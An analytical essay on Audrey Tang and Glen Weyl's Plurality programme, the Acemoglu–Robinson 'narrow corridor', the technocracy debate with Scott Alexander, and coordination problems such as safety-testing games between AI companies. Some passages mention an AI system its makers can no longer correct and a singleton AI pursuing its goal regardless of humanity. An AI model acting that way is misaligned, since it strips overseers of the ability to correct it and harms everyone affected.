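# Plurality and collaborative technology as a path between technocratic centralism and libertarian fragmentation

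## The two dangers and the search for a path between them

Plurality is a programme for technology that helps people cooperate across their social differences. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Glen Weyl, an American economist at Microsoft, set it out in a 2024 book of the same name. The tools they favour include software that finds statements acceptable to opposed groups, voting rules that let people show how strongly they care, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery. *Plurality* describes the programme as a path between techno-libertarianism and the centralised governance of AI.

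The first danger is that a single actor gains control of advanced AI, and with it power that nobody else can check. That actor could be a government, a company, a faction within either, or an AI system that its makers can no longer correct.

At the other extreme, dangerous capabilities spread among many actors who cannot restrain one another. A small group might use a widely available model to help design a pathogen. Rival companies might each cut their safety testing because none trusts the others to maintain theirs. A disaster can happen even if nobody wants one, because nobody can stop the least careful actor.

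The obvious remedy for each danger makes the other worse. To prevent home-made bioweapons, a government can license AI models, monitor their users and control the chips, but a would-be despot would want the same powers. It can guard against despotism by letting everyone have the models, but nobody can then take them back. In *Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl and Tang attribute the case for control to a school of thought they call Technocracy. Its adherents fear that AI will escape human direction, so they want strong, often centralised, control over access to it. Adherents of the opposing school, which Weyl and Tang call Libertarianism, want to use cryptography and markets to free individuals from collective control altogether.

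### The narrow corridor

The idea that a free society faces threats from two sides comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. People need a state to protect them from domination by others, but the state can also oppress them. Acemoglu explains in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that a society too weak to contest the state ends up under despotism, but if society is too strong relative to the state, the state cannot protect its citizens. Liberty survives in the corridor between these two outcomes. In an interview with Nick Spencer for *Prospect* magazine, Robinson cited China as a case of the state dominating society, and Yemen and Lebanon as cases of society dominating the state.

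Staying in the corridor takes continual effort from both the state and society. The state tries to regulate society, people organise to hold the state to account, and each grows stronger in response to the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in which the runners end up where they began.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the idea into a formal model with two players, an elite that controls the state and a civil society. The elite builds state capacity, such as the ability to collect taxes, while society builds its ability to organise and act together. Both kinds of capacity help to provide public goods, but each side also uses its capacity to compete over who sets policy. Chance affects who wins, so greater capacity does not guarantee victory. Above a certain threshold,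 additional capacity takes fewer resources to build. For example, a state that has already trained and stationed its tax officers can extend the system with fewer resources than it needed to start it.

In this account, where a country ends up depends on the relative strength of its elite and its society at the start. If the elite begins far ahead, it dominates and the state becomes despotic, as in early modern Prussia. If society begins far ahead, very little state capacity develops, as in Montenegro with its clans. If the two are evenly matched, competition strengthens both and an inclusive state emerges, as in Switzerland.

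In their model, the inclusive state has more capacity in the long run than the despotic one, because an elite that already dominates has less reason to keep building it. Freedom and state capacity can therefore grow together, and a free society does not have to become more despotic to be safe. Weyl and Tang's argument depends on something similar being true of AI.

In the model, the same increase in state power can move a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced one out of it. By this logic, a new surveillance system might help a government that cannot police its own streets but ruin a democracy that already can. The model also implies that despotism becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts, which is a reason to doubt that one actor could take charge of AI for a dangerous period and then hand power back.

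These are inferences by analogy. Acemoglu and Robinson model how a single polity develops over the long run, whereas AI companies operate across borders and release new systems within months. Their model is useful for forming hypotheses about AI, but it is not evidence for them.

### How Weyl and Tang adapt the corridor

In Weyl and Tang's version, information technology is narrowing the corridor between social collapse and authoritarian rule from both sides. They call the pressure towards collapse "anti-social" and the pressure towards authoritarian rule "centralizing".

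In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang give cryptocurrency as one example of an anti-social technology. Digital currencies did not fit existing financial rules, which they argue opened the way to fraud, speculation and tax evasion. The harm goes beyond the people who lose money, because a state that cannot collect taxes or enforce its laws can do little else for its citizens. They extend this argument to catastrophic risks, saying that a society that has lost its shared sense of what is happening, and its ability to act on it, will cope badly with bioweapons or with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

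They point to facial recognition in Russia as an example of the centralizing pressure. For several years the authorities there have used it to identify people who took part in protests and detain them afterwards. The police can wait until protesters have gone home instead of confronting a crowd, which makes it less risky for the regime to remove dissenters on a large scale. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government has also used facial recognition to enforce conscription.

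Weyl and Tang acknowledge that the evidence only imperfectly supports some of the complaints against technology that they repeat. They note, for instance, that scholars dispute how much social media has contributed to political polarisation. They also note that a technology can have different effects in different places. Young Nigerians used social media and cryptocurrency to challenge an authoritarian state in the #EndSARS movement of 2020, so a tool that Weyl and Tang class as anti-social may have served democracy there.

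*Plurality*'s adaptation of Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor does not quite fit the original. For Acemoglu and Robinson, a weak state arises where society is strong, in the sense that people can organise well enough to resist the elite. But many of the anti-social technologies in *Plurality* isolate people and make it harder for them to organise at all. In the formal model, a society that loses this ability drifts towards despotism. Tax evasion by cryptocurrency does fit the original, since it weakens the state directly. Fragmentation could therefore lead to a world of many unrestrained actors, but it may equally leave a population unable to resist whoever takes control. In that case, the two dangers are less opposed than the image of a corridor suggests.

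Acemoglu's view of liberty raises a further difficulty for Plurality, much of which consists of institutional design. He told MIT News that liberty comes from people mobilising to defend their freedoms, not from "clever institutional design". Plurality's defenders can reply that good tools make mobilisation easier, and that a society must build its ability to organise if it is to stay in the corridor. It is an empirical question whether the tools do this or only give governments a more agreeable way to consult.

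### Tang, Weyl and the book

Tang entered government through a protest movement. A free-software programmer born in Taipei in 1981, she joined g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a volunteer movement that has built open-source alternatives to government websites since 2012. In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks over a trade deal with Beijing. Tang recalled in July 2026 on the interview programme Open Commons that she had carried a 450-metre network cable into the building so that the protesters could broadcast the proceedings.

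The government responded by bringing in some of its critics. In a transcript on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that the cabinet took her on as a "reverse mentor", a young adviser to ministers, and that she became a full-time minister in 2016. She was first a minister without portfolio, then headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from August 2022 until May 2024, and has been an ambassador-at-large since October 2024. She wrote her 2016 job description as a poem, and ended it by urging people who hear about an approaching singularity to remember that "the plurality is here". The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves itself beyond human control.

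Weyl came to the subject from economic theory. In 2018 he and the legal scholar Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, which proposed new auctions, taxes and voting rules for sharing wealth and power more widely. Weyl (2020) criticized the book in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*. He still valued many of its ideas, but he now saw in it both an "atomistic individualism" and an authoritarian, technocratic view of social change.

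Weyl illustrated the fault with an auction. Standard theory treats all bidders as rivals who care only about getting the object and keeping their own money. Suppose that two colleagues in a New York office bid for a painting against a local public gallery, to which both donate, and a developing country that wants the work back. Each colleague would be nearly as happy for the other to win, since the painting would hang in their shared office, and would much rather see the gallery win than the foreign government. Three of the four bidders are in effect partly on the same side. The auction seems impartial but is not, because its rules do not account for the connections between bidders. He concluded that designers should worry less about selfish individuals and more about people's tendency to favour their own group.

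This self-criticism also explains why he came to see the two extremes as related. A theorist who leaves out families, churches, unions and cities has only individuals and the state to work with, so any change has to come from the state. On this account, extreme individualism and rule by experts begin from the same omission. By February 2022 he was calling the alternative "Plurality". In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) adopted the term for the direction he wanted technology to take, and credited Tang and the political philosopher Danielle Allen among those who had taught him most.

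The book followed in April 2024. Weyl and Tang wrote it in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share and revise code, and gave up their copyright so that anyone may copy it. TIME counted more than 100 online collaborators. In *About the Authors*, Weyl and Tang credit dozens of community members with "most of the total work". Weyl's own project page, Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, calls it the first fully open-source, democratically governed book and says contributors used purpose-built software to govern the text. By working this way, Weyl and Tang tried their ideas on their own work, at a scale where a bad decision does little harm.

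### Terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips needed to train and run those models. Because the clusters are expensive and few, they are a natural point of control for a regulator or for a company pursuing its own aims.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or organisation, often over many steps. An agent asked to organise a conference might book the hall, write to the speakers and pay the deposits, while a chatbot would offer advice. Agents matter to Plurality because they can do harm without a person involved at each step, and because they can pose as citizens in systems that count opinions or votes.

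A central controller is a single actor that can compel or prevent conduct everywhere that matters for a given risk. If only a few chip clusters could produce a dangerous model, controlling those clusters might be enough, but if the model ran on a laptop, the controller would have to reach into every home. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world, which could be a world government. The singleton Tang has in mind on Open Commons is an AI system that trains ever more capable successors until it can pursue its goal regardless of what humanity wants, and she defines Plurality as the opposite of this.

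A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, but these usually take effect only if a government or parliament acts on them. In 2024, when fraudulent advertisements were spreading on Taiwanese social media, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers drew 447 of them by stratified random sampling, a lottery that fixes each group's share of the places in advance. The members met online in tables of ten. Such a lottery can balance an assembly by traits like age and region, but people who answer a government text message may still differ in other ways from those who ignore it.

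### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In their 2024 book, Weyl and Tang listed AI systems that rapidly improve themselves among the catastrophic risks that might emerge. In July 2026 Tang told Open Commons that people now saw one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, training another, Luna, with no human involvement after the first prompt. She offered no evidence, so it is safer to read this as a report of what alarms people than as an established fact. She said she shared some of the worry because the gap in accountability seemed to be widening.

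In the same interview she described an assistant that her family had built for her father. It runs on an ordinary Mac using Gemma 4, a model whose trained parameters Google lets anyone download, and it can read most of his handwriting. Tang also uses a copy of her own assistant with the network switched off, so it cannot contact any company's servers. A family assistant is harmless, and Tang sees such local models as a reason for hope. But the same independence from companies would also help someone with worse intentions avoid regulators. Misuse of AI by scattered actors has already done harm on a smaller scale. The fraudulent advertisements of 2024 used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to put the face of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on false investment offers, and retired engineers and shopkeepers lost their savings.

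Frontier developers may be gaining power that few outsiders can check, while useful models spread to machines that nobody supervises. To handle catastrophic risks without a central controller, distributed societies would need enough coordination capacity, meaning the ability to detect a shared problem, agree on a response and secure compliance in time. Can tools for cooperation across differences provide it?

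## What Plurality is and how it differs from technocracy and libertarianism

Plurality rests on the older idea of pluralism, which Weyl defines as a social philosophy that values diverse social and cultural groups and helps them thrive and cooperate. He reserves the word Plurality for technology that supports this philosophy. His definition of pluralism has two sides, one about institutions and the other about knowledge.

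Institutional pluralism holds that groups such as churches and linguistic communities matter in themselves, not only as a means for individuals to get what they want. It also holds that no single group, whether a nation or humanity as a whole, ranks above all the others. Weyl's examples include the US Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population, and the European Union, which combines a parliament whose seats are allotted roughly by population with a council of national governments.

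Epistemic pluralism is the view that no single way of knowing is enough to order a society well. Weyl, an economist, gives the example that economists start from scarcity and individual choice while sociologists start from collective goods and shared meanings, and these premises contradict each other. Attempts to join such fields seldom replace them. For example, economists and psychologists who worked together created another field, behavioural economics.

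Supporters of pluralism in this broad sense have included Corrado Gini, the statistician behind the standard measure of inequality. He led the design of a system of representation by industry that replaced parliament under Mussolini. Weyl therefore adds the conditions that groups must be able to form and change, must answer to their members, and should look for common goals instead of merely tolerating one another.

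He then turns the philosophy into principles for designing institutions. Groups should have a standing beyond the sum of their members. Under subsidiarity, each group should run the affairs that mainly concern it, while broader bodies deal with relations between groups. The rules between groups should favour none of them, and the list of recognised groups should change as society does. The most distinctive principle is cooperation across diversity, which gives a proposal more weight when its supporters come from many different groups than when the same number come from a single group.

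### Why relationships come first

The view of the person behind these principles comes from Georg Simmel, one of the founders of sociology. *Connected Society*, in *Plurality*, credits him with the idea of the "web" as a critique of the individualist concept of identity. In an isolated village, people work, worship and celebrate with the same neighbours, so they share most of their identity. In a city, a woman may work with one circle, worship with another and campaign with a third. On Simmel's account, she comes to feel unique, and is an individual, because hardly anyone else belongs to the same combination of groups.

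Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, contributed to the book and later wrote a long commentary on it, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024). He says the book's core idea is to treat the connections between people, as well as the people themselves, as basic objects of design.

If Simmel is right, a designer who treats people as independent units will make errors. Weyl illustrates this with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote in a large group is almost certain to be right. But members of the same political tribe tend to make the same mistakes.

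A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people make equally reliable estimates of a quantity, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten independent estimates. Adding another thousand people from the same group would barely change this number, but adding a thousand from a group whose errors are unrelated to the first group's would double it.

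This is a good argument for seeking agreement across groups on questions that have a right answer. It is weaker for disputes about values, where broad agreement shows that a proposal is acceptable but not that it is correct. The designer also has to know which people tend to make the same errors, and people may have reasons to hide their ties to each other.

### The two rival visions

*Plurality* takes the names of its three visions from the computer game *Civilization VI*, where players choose between "Synthetic Technocracy", "Corporate Libertarianism" and "Digital Democracy".

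In the technocratic vision, AI makes goods so cheap that material scarcity ends. The gains could go to the few who control the systems, so the state redistributes them, usually through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Machines eventually surpass human abilities in general, and human thought has little measurable use. Weyl and Tang name OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Reid Hoffman as leading advocates, and they see the same outlook in China's national plan for AI. Buterin adds that in this vision, the political views of people outside the elite are unimportant.

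In the Libertarian vision, cryptography and network protocols replace politics, and individuals trade in markets free of government regulation. Its adherents favour digital currencies and new private jurisdictions, including floating cities. Weyl and Tang regard the investor Peter Thiel as its central intellectual leader. An individual's main protection in such a society is the right to leave any system that exploits them.

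According to Buterin, Weyl expects each vision to fail in its own way. Libertarianism risks conflict, because people fail to coordinate. Technocracy risks centralisation and authoritarian rule. Democracy in its present form risks stagnation, and so may lose out to both. Existing democracies already offer a compromise between the extremes, so Plurality has to work better than they do.

The practice Tang calls "fork and merge" best separates Plurality from the politics of exit. Programmers fork open-source software when they copy its code and develop the copy separately, and they merge when the original project accepts their changes. The g0v movement did this with Taiwanese government websites. Anyone who changed the "o" in a government web address to a zero reached a shadow version of the site, where they could discuss individual budget items with other citizens. Tang says that many of these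 projects became so popular that ministries adopted the code, and the official site then looked exactly like g0v's version.

Buterin contrasts this with the programme of Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who wants people to found new communities with their own institutions. Buterin's example is laboratory-grown meat, which Florida banned in 2024. Srinivasan would ask how supporters and opponents could each have their own city, whereas Weyl and Tang would ask how people could be free to eat either kind of meat while remaining in one society and cooperating on everything else.

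Fork and merge lets critics prove that something better is possible, but the ministry still decides whether to adopt it. The method also depends on the original being easy to copy. A few volunteers can rebuild a website, but outsiders cannot fork a model whose parameters a frontier developer keeps secret, and they would need frontier-scale computing power to train a rival.

### Neighbouring ideas

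Ordinary liberal pluralism protects people's freedom to form groups and otherwise treats them as equal individuals under common laws. In the *Plurality* chapter *The Lost Dao*, Weyl and Tang complain that almost every liberal democracy celebrates diversity but forces its institutions into a "monist atomist mold". They blame the limits of older information systems, which could handle only simple and uniform categories. They hope better technology would let institutions take account of people's actual ties and draw on their differences.

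Giving groups formal standing has its own dangers. Weyl counts Lebanon, which allocates positions of power by religious community, among the best-known examples of plural institutions. Robinson cited Lebanon as a state too weak for its society. Recognising groups does not enable them to act together, and a fixed division of offices can reward leaders who keep the groups divided. Weyl wants the list of groups to adapt for this reason, but somebody must then decide which new groups to recognise.

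Plurality is closer to the polycentric governance associated with Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied communities that managed their fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a polycentric system, many centres of authority make rules in overlapping areas and adjust to one another. Weyl accepts "polycentrism" as an accurate, if less accessible, name for his position. The main difference is that Ostrom studied why some existing institutions lasted, whereas Weyl and Tang want to build new ones with digital tools. Her findings support their belief that people can govern shared resources without a single ruler, but do not show that software can extend this to millions of strangers.

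Finally, plain decentralisation means spreading a task over many separate points. Weyl argues that their number matters less than their independence. If a hundred computers jointly approve payments but sixty of them run the same software, a single virus could capture the majority. Ten computers with nothing in common might be safer. He favours a "network of networks", the early internet's model, in which local communities run their own systems and agree on ways to connect them.

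### What "without a central controller" means

Weyl and Tang do not want to abolish the state. In *The Lost Dao* they credit the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, with funding the network that became the internet. The private telephone monopoly AT&T had dismissed one of the network's key ideas, a design with many centres that could route messages around damage. Weyl and Tang trace many of the internet's later faults to the government's retreat from funding and shaping it, and they want public investment to return. In *An email from Glen Weyl* (2018), Weyl had already told the economist Tyler Cowen that collective organisations should play a larger role than standard libertarian theory allows, with some tax-based support.

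"Without a central controller" therefore means that no single actor has the last word everywhere, not that nobody may compel anybody. The police may arrest someone who is making a pathogen, and a regulator may close an unsafe laboratory, provided that courts and voters can restrain them. Weyl and Tang also reject world government as the way to coordinate across great social distances, and they see more promise in global markets that take account of social ties.

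This line may be hard to maintain for AI. If all the chips capable of training some dangerous system were in one country, that country's licensing agency would have central control over that risk, however democratic the country was. Weyl's principles do not settle whether a pluralist should accept such an agency, since voters can hold it to account, or should divide its powers among several bodies and accept slower decisions.

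### Testing the case for a third path

Weyl and Tang's case for Plurality rests on five claims:

- Rule by experts fails because experts overlook things that matter to other people.
- A society based on contract and exit cannot deal with shared dangers.
- Democracy in its present form is too slow to keep up.
- Societies can choose the direction in which technology develops.
- Tools for cooperation can make democracies capable enough to hold their own.

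The claim about experts has provoked the most debate. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defines technocracy as the view that most policy should be left to experts with formal training, while the public judges only the final results. He argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that its designers are unlikely to notice a gap that does not affect people like themselves. If outsiders can object only at the end, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the design.

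One of Weyl's examples is the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s. Historians dispute how far Stalin intended the deaths. In Weyl's account, Stalin's circle wanted to extract as much grain as the region could sustain, but mistook early warnings of hunger for the work of enemies and often punished the people who gave them. Others then kept quiet until it was too late. His other examples include the planned city of Brasília and the rapid privatisations in Russia and Poland. He saw the same outlook in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to direct charitable giving, and in the related online "rationalist" community.

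In a rebuttal, *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, Scott Alexander (2021), a prominent blogger in that community, objects that Weyl merges several separate questions, including whether planners impose change from above, whether they follow a rule or their own judgement, and whether they consult the people affected. Some of the people Weyl criticizes do not fit his definition of technocracy. Robert Moses, who remade much of New York, had no training in urban planning, and the architect of Brasília never tested his design against a control. Alexander also gives cases in which experts were right to override popular resistance, such as compulsory vaccination and the desegregation of American schools.

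Alexander sees formal rules as protection against the powerful. A short algorithm for drawing electoral districts may be crude, but it leaves less room for cheating than a committee of partisans, and anyone can inspect it.

A few months before COVID-19 arrived, Weyl criticised effective altruists for their attention to very unlikely disasters, including biological ones. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder in the movement, spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. In this case, people who relied on calculation recognised a danger that most others neglected.

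Replying in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had a limited grasp of rationalist views. He said his essay was partly self-criticism, since he designs formal mechanisms for a living. He objected to designers who would not justify their work to people who think differently, not to formal mechanisms themselves. He pointed out that school desegregation followed decades of community activism, and he named Taiwan, where Tang helped lead the response, as the country that had handled COVID-19 best.

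Others were not fully persuaded by either man. *On Scott contra Weyl*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, criticises Alexander's examples but agrees that governments need more technocrats. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* turns the example of Taiwan against Weyl. It argues that the COVID-19 plan he helped develop at Harvard was much worse than Tang's response.

Alexander is right that Weyl's definition of technocracy is too broad, and his examples show that expert rule sometimes works. But a narrower claim still holds: experts need outside criticism while there is still time to change the design. The two men disagree less on this than their tone suggests, since Alexander wants rules that anyone can inspect and Weyl wants rules that people outside the profession can understand and challenge.

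The objection to exit refutes the case for a society based on exit alone, because moving to another city does not protect anyone from a pandemic that starts in the old one. Many libertarians hold a less extreme position. They accept a minimal state that prevents violence, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did in 1974. Such a state could prosecute a bioterrorist, but it would have more difficulty justifying taxes for vaccines and disease monitoring.

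*Plurality* offers economic evidence of stagnation. US productivity grew about twice as fast in the middle decades of the twentieth century as in the half-century that followed. Weyl and Tang link the slowdown to technology that replaces workers and to policies that leave development to free markets. They acknowledge that economists also study other causes, such as the decline of unions and the growing difficulty of innovation. The slowdown is a reason to look for alternatives, but it does not show that Plurality would do better.

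The history of the internet supports the claim that societies can steer technology, since a public agency backed a design that a private monopoly had turned down. Rapid progress in AI could still take away that choice. Buterin points out that if capabilities grow faster than exponentially, one actor's small lead eventually becomes overwhelming. He proposes limiting property rights, so that whoever builds something very powerful owns only part of it, and funding public goods democratically. But someone would have to enforce those limits against the leader before the leader became too strong. The proposal therefore assumes that much of the capacity Plurality is supposed to create already exists.

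Only experience can test the remaining claim, that cooperative tools can work. Weyl acknowledged in 2022 that Plurality might prove unworkable or undesirable.

### The objection to a single goal for AI

In his reply to Alexander, Weyl mentioned that he was writing a paper on AI with Divya Siddarth. *How AI Fails Us* appeared later in 2021, with Acemoglu and Danielle Allen among its other co-authors. It argues that the AI field's main goal has become building autonomous machines that outperform people. According to the paper, this goal misunderstands intelligence, which is largely social, and concentrates power in an engineering elite. It favors pursuing many approaches that help people create and cooperate, and cites Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as successes.

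In his essay on pluralism, Weyl similarly objects to the hope that one "general" intelligence, aligned with human desires, could replace the messy work of cooperation. Relying on such a system would violate both sides of pluralism, because it would give one system too much power and treat one kind of reasoning as sufficient.

Weyl and Tang trace their alternative to J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office in the early 1960s and called for a partnership between people and computers. But as *The Lost Dao* records, Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks, after a "fairly long interim" of partnership. If he was right, higher productivity will not always be a reason to build AI that complements people. General-purpose models have also proved useful for Plurality's own ends. The assistant that Tang's family built for her father,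 for example, runs on one. The warning about concentrated power still applies if the general-purpose approach succeeds, and becomes more serious.

### Whether anyone holds the extremes, and what Plurality rules out

Alexander remarks that nobody defends technocracy, since people use the word only for things they dislike. The exponents listed in *Plurality* are a mixed group, ranging from the Chinese government's AI plan to the American journalist Ezra Klein, whose work Weyl and Tang see as a milder form of the same ideas. Libertarianism has clearer leaders and texts, such as *The Sovereign Individual*, but the label does not fit all of them neatly. Thiel has been a major funder of Donald Trump, and Weyl and Tang acknowledge that nationalism is hard to reconcile with a creed that opposes every kind of collective.

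Technocracy and libertarianism are best understood here as simplified extremes. Someone who wants the most dangerous AI models to be licensed, with a parliament overseeing the licensing, fits neither. But people can create the dangers associated with each vision without believing in it. A company may concentrate power because it fears falling behind its competitors, and a hobbyist may release a dangerous tool without having any political theory.

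Plurality rejects some arrangements, including permanent rule by one AI system, groups whose leaders answer to nobody, and reliance on exit alone. It gives much less guidance on the choices that remain. Weyl raises this objection himself and adds the more worrying one that people with technical skill could use the vagueness to design rules that look neutral but serve their own interests. He hopes, but does not claim to have shown, that a small number of rules will work well under many assumptions, which would leave less room for manipulation.

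Plurality's principles can support different political positions. In Buterin's example, a pluralist might welcome billionaires as a source of variety in a world of similar nation states, or more active states as a source of variety in a world of similar billionaires. He expects people to choose based on their existing views of each, and recommends Plurality as a complement to other political ideas. In AI policy, two people could likewise accept all of Weyl's principles and still disagree about whether frontier developers should need a licence or whether they should publish their models. The principles require that affected groups have a say, but do not specify who decides when those groups disagree and there is little time.

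## What coordination capacity is and what catastrophic risks demand of it

A society needs coordination capacity to act before a disaster, and giving every affected group a say does not guarantee that it will. Detection, agreement, compliance and speed are separate tests for the tools that Weyl and Tang propose, and a failure on any one of them cannot be offset by the others.

Detection depends on whether people who notice a problem can reach those who decide. In the 1980s, scientists believed that Canada's northern cod were recovering, so the government allowed generous catches and subsidised new boats. Fishers near the shore were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the scientists had tuned their models to data from offshore boats. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists these errors among the causes of the fishery's collapse.

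A response needs enough support to survive once people feel its burdens, though that support need not be unanimous. Agreement can also make compliance easier. In Maine, the authorities imposed rules on fishing for cod and similar species. They based the rules on models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low. Lobster fishers had a strong influence on the rules for their fishery and very largely obeyed them. The two fisheries differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that agreement improved compliance.

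The time available to respond depends on the danger. Tang told the AI Now Institute that Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertisements met in March 2024, the government published draft laws in May, and the legislature had passed them by July. Four months is quick for legislation, but a new respiratory virus can spread worldwide in less time.

### Four kinds of problem

People fail to act together for different reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

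**Disagreement** is the most familiar obstacle to coordination. Suppose two towns share a river, and only one believes the dam upstream is unsafe. An inspection might settle this dispute about facts. If both accept the inspector's report but one cares more about fish and the other about irrigation, they disagree about values, and further evidence may not help. They need a compromise or a decision process the loser will accept.

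Communication can do a lot to help people coordinate. Dietz and colleagues describe a dispute over how to regulate the Mississippi. Engineers, landowners, environmental groups and academics helped build a shared computer model of the river. After testing it against historical data, most of them trusted it, and they reached a consensus on how to manage the river.

**Assurance** problems arise when everyone would do their part if they were confident that others would. For example, two AI companies might each have to decide whether to run a costly safety test before releasing a model. In each cell of the table, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Higher numbers are better.

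| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips the test** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by testing if B tests and skipping if B skips. Both prefer that both test, but either may skip testing for fear that the other will skip. With these payoffs, A should test only if it thinks the chance that B will test is above two-thirds. Talking to B can give A that confidence, especially if each company lets the other check what it does.

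In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. A small change in the payoffs is enough to create one:

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips the test** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A gains one point by skipping the tests, whether or not B tests, and B is in the same position. Both therefore skip and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Promising to test does not change this if the companies care only about their payoffs. A two-point fine for skipping would change it if inspectors caught more than half of the offenders, because the expected fine would then exceed the one-point gain.

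The companies' beliefs can determine which of the two tables applies. A company that thinks an untested model will mainly hurt other people may face a prisoner's dilemma. If evidence persuades it that an accident would ruin the company too, the same decision may become an assurance problem. Communication can help by changing people's view of their own interests, even when their promises aren't credible.

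In a **weakest-link** problem, the least careful participant determines the result for everyone. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest or only the largest contribution to a public good counts. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, as donations to a park do. Suppose four laboratories store the same deadly virus and we score their security from 0 to 10. The table shows what their efforts would achieve under each rule.

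| Security at the four laboratories | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 1 | 28 | 1 | 9 |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 31 | 1 | 10 |
| 9, 9, 9, 5 | 32 | 5 | 9 |

Preventing a pathogen from escaping a laboratory is a weakest-link problem, so if one of four laboratories is careless, improvements at the other three achieve nothing. Finding a vaccine is closer to a best-shot problem, since one success can protect everyone if the discoverer shares it.

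People who want a weakest-link good have a strong reason to contribute to it, because nobody else's effort can replace their own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer report experiments in which free riding, or leaving the effort to others, was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

Among people who all want safety, a weakest-link problem is an assurance problem with many players, and it gets harder as their number grows. If the company in the assurance example had ten rivals instead of one, and a single careless rival could spoil the result, it would need to be about 96% confident that each one will be careful to be two-thirds confident that all ten will, assuming their decisions are independent. Communication may build that much confidence in a small industry, but it doesn't protect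 against someone who wants the virus to escape.

### How far people cooperate without a ruler

The prisoner's dilemma assumes selfish players, but real people often cooperate more than this predicts. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, report that predictions based on pure self-interest fail in laboratory experiments and in the field when people can talk, punish one another or make new rules. The paper distinguishes people who never cooperate, those who cooperate only if assured that others will not exploit them, those who cooperate first in the hope that others will reciprocate, and perhaps a few genuine altruists. Cooperation can emerge and grow if not too many people are selfish at the start.

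People can also make credible commitments without a government or other outside authority to enforce them, as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner argued in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation systems have repeatedly made binding agreements, watched one another and punished those who cheated.

A group that can talk can also agree on penalties, which widens what communication can achieve in a prisoner's dilemma. But its members must be able to identify cheats and penalise them, and there must be enough time for the penalty to change behaviour. Fishers can shun a neighbour who takes too much this season and see whether he behaves better in the next. Such correction comes too late if the first offence is a catastrophe.

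### The arithmetic of many dangerous actors

Suppose that *n* actors can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. One actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of any real risk.

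| Situation | Actors | Annual risk from each | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% | over 99.9% |
| Everyone becomes ten times safer | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 9.5% | about 63% |
| 99% of actors fully restrained | 10 | 0.1% | about 1% | about 9.5% |

A general improvement in behaviour therefore delays a catastrophe but may not prevent it. If everyone becomes ten times more careful, a society faces the same danger over a decade that it previously faced in a year. Fully restraining 99% of the actors reduces the risk more, but only while the total number of actors stays fixed. If the capability spreads to 100,000 people, the unrestrained 1% amounts to 1,000 actors, and the annual risk returns to 63%.

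The assumption of independence can fail in two ways. First, actors may share a source of failure. If all 1,000 relied on the same software and could fail only together, the annual chance of a catastrophe would be just 0.1%, but every system would fail at once. Second, one actor's conduct can change another's. A company that cuts its safety tests pressures its rivals to do the same, and an attack can inspire imitators.

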